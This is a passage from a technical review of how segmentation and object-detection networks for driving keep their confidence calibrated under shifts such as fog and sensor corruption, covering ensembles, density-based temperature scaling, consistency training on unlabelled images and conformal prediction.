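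Under the shift from GTA to Cityscapes, the ensemble's error was 1.1 points, compared with an average of 6.1 for its members and 4.1 for the best single member. The ensemble also seems to have ranked pixels better. When Cygert and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that 95% of the accepted pixels were correct, recall was 71.2% for the ensemble and 56.5% for one of its members, though the ensemble's higher accuracy accounts for some of that difference.

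These results look much better than those of Kirscher and colleagues, whose ensembles still had substantial error. One difference is that their networks shared an architecture and training procedure, while Cygert and colleagues varied both the backbone and the augmentation. More varied networks are less likely to share a mistake. But the ensemble of five has both more networks and more kinds of augmentation than the ensemble of three, so the comparison cannot show which of the two lowered the error.

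The measures differ too. Kirscher and colleagues calculate calibration error for each image and then average it. Cygert and colleagues do not report BDD results separately by weather or time of day, so their error of 1.1 points could hide overconfidence at night, as in the earlier example of pooling.

An ensemble of five models requires five complete runs per image. Cygert and colleagues mention designs that need less computation because the members share most of their weights, but did not test them.

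### Corrections based on feature density

A correction could also raise the temperature where a network's features are unusual. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) do this for 3D object detection, where the network draws boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. Their networks compute a feature vector for each candidate object. A density model trained on the vectors of correctly detected objects measures how similar a new vector is to them.

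Let $d$ be the log-density of a candidate, rescaled so that calibration images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its temperature is

$$T(d) = T\,\big(1 + \gamma \tanh(s\,d)\big)$$

where $s$ controls how strongly density affects the temperature and $\gamma$ limits the change. If $s$ is negative, unusual features raise the temperature. Take $T = 1.36$ from the earlier example, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $s = -1$. For a gap of 4, confidence is 0.95 at average density and 0.88 three standard deviations below it. The limit prevents extreme corrections, but in this example it also prevents the confidence from ever reaching the 0.75 that matches accuracy in fog.

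Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted all the settings on ordinary images and tested them on ten kinds of sensor corruption at three strengths. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between confidence and the share of correct detections. Each correction has separate settings for each class. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from confidence to the probability of being correct.

| Correction | Camera, without density | Camera, with density | Laser scanner, without density | Laser scanner, with density |
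|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | – | 22.5 | – |
| Temperature scaling | 10.3 | 9.7 | 13.4 | 13.0 |
| Isotonic regression | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

Density lowered the error in every case here, but by at most 0.6 points. Choosing a better ordinary correction made a larger difference. Density helped more when Beemelmanns and colleagues trained the camera network and its corrections on scenes from Boston and tested them in Singapore. There, it lowered the error with isotonic regression from 5.1 points to 3.6.

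The correction changes the ranking as well as the level, because candidates with equal logits can have different densities. The density model took 9.0 milliseconds for 300 candidates on an A100 GPU. A simpler Gaussian mixture took 0.6 milliseconds, but with the camera network its error was 7.43 points, almost the same as the 7.45 points for isotonic regression without density.

This might not work for segmentation. A street image has millions of pixels instead of a few hundred candidates, so the method could require much more computation. A more basic problem is that density scores ranked segmentation errors poorly in the simulated dusk and rain described earlier, so a correction based on them could lower confidence on the wrong pixels. Researchers could test this by comparing local temperature scaling with and without a density term on ACDC.

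### Learning from unlabelled images of the new conditions

Unlabelled images of unfamiliar conditions, such as fog, can still be useful when labelling them is too expensive. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) uses the consistency of a network's predictions as a substitute for labels. The method alters an unlabelled image in two ways, for example by changing the crop and the colours, and segments both versions. A pixel that gets the same class in both is probably classified correctly, while one that gets different classes must be wrong in at least one version.

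One segmentation network compares each pixel's feature vector with a prototype for every known class, which is the average direction of that class's vectors in the labelled images. It measures the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. The network gives the pixel the label of the most similar class, or marks it as uncertain if every similarity is below a threshold $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a pixel whose highest similarities are 0.62 to road and 0.35 to sidewalk is labelled road, while one with 0.41 and 0.35 is marked as uncertain.

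Training on the unlabelled images rewards consistent labels only where the network is certain, so the network can either learn to label a pixel consistently or become uncertain about it by moving the pixel's features away from all the prototypes. Other losses keep the features and prototypes spread out, and an ordinary loss on labelled images teaches the network the known classes.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on more than 700 newly labelled images from three driving environments, ranging from dense city streets to off-road tracks. In the hardest of the three, it improved the area under the ROC curve for detecting errors by up to 10.7% and the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 19.2%, compared with other methods for estimating uncertainty or detecting unfamiliar input. Both metrics measure how well the method ranks pixels by uncertainty. Training also affects which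 pixels fall below the threshold, and therefore how many are marked uncertain, but neither metric measures whether that share is appropriate. The method needs only a single pass at run time.

This method lets the network see the shift during training, because it uses unlabelled images from the environment in which the network will work. Good results there therefore do not show how the network's uncertainty would behave in another environment. The method may also relax the ban on outlier data, since the unlabelled images can contain unknown objects, such as a horse on the road, and training can push their features away from the known classes. These objects then serve as outlier examples, even though nobody selects or marks them.

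Consistency is also an imperfect substitute for correctness. If a network labels a foggy road as sidewalk in both versions of the image, training would treat those pixels as certain and strengthen the mistake. The members of an ensemble can similarly agree on a wrong label.

Cygert and colleagues used unlabelled images more simply, to improve the segmentation itself. They labelled Cityscapes and BDD images with their ensemble, kept the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, and trained a single network on them. Mean intersection-over-union reached 44.0% on Cityscapes and 54.2% on BDD, compared with 41.2% and 51.4% when the network trained on its own confident predictions. The trained network runs as fast as any single network. But they did not report its calibration, and training on confident predictions as if they were certain could well make it overconfident.

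### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of classes that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It needs $n$ labelled calibration examples. For each one, compute $s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}$, where $p_{y_i}$ is the probability the network gave the correct class. To miss the correct class at most a share $\alpha$ of the time, let $q$ be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of these values. The prediction for a new example $x$ is then the set

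$$\mathcal{C}(x) = \{c : 1 - p_c(x) \le q\}, \qquad P\big(y \in \mathcal{C}(x)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest value. If $q$ is 0.8, the set contains every class with probability at least 0.2. The guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are badly calibrated, but it assumes that the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Clear and foggy images are not exchangeable. If the network gives the correct class a probability below 0.2 on 30% of foggy pixels, the sets contain the correct class on only 70% of those images' pixels. If the network labels a foggy road as sidewalk with 97% probability, the set contains only sidewalk.

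Related methods control other risks, such as the share of road pixels a system misses, under the same assumption. In a 2026 study of Lisbon street scenes, dataset shift weakened this control.

Even on familiar images, pixels within one image are not exchangeable with pixels from another, because neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together. Treating each image, rather than each pixel, as one calibration example avoids this problem but requires more labelled images. The guarantee is also an average, so the prediction sets can fail more than 10% of the time on pedestrians if they fail less often on road.

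Conformal prediction converts the underlying score into a set of classes, with one comparison per class, and leaves the score and its ranking unchanged. Developers could restore the guarantee for fog by calibrating on labelled foggy images, but the guarantee would then apply only to fog like that in the calibration set.
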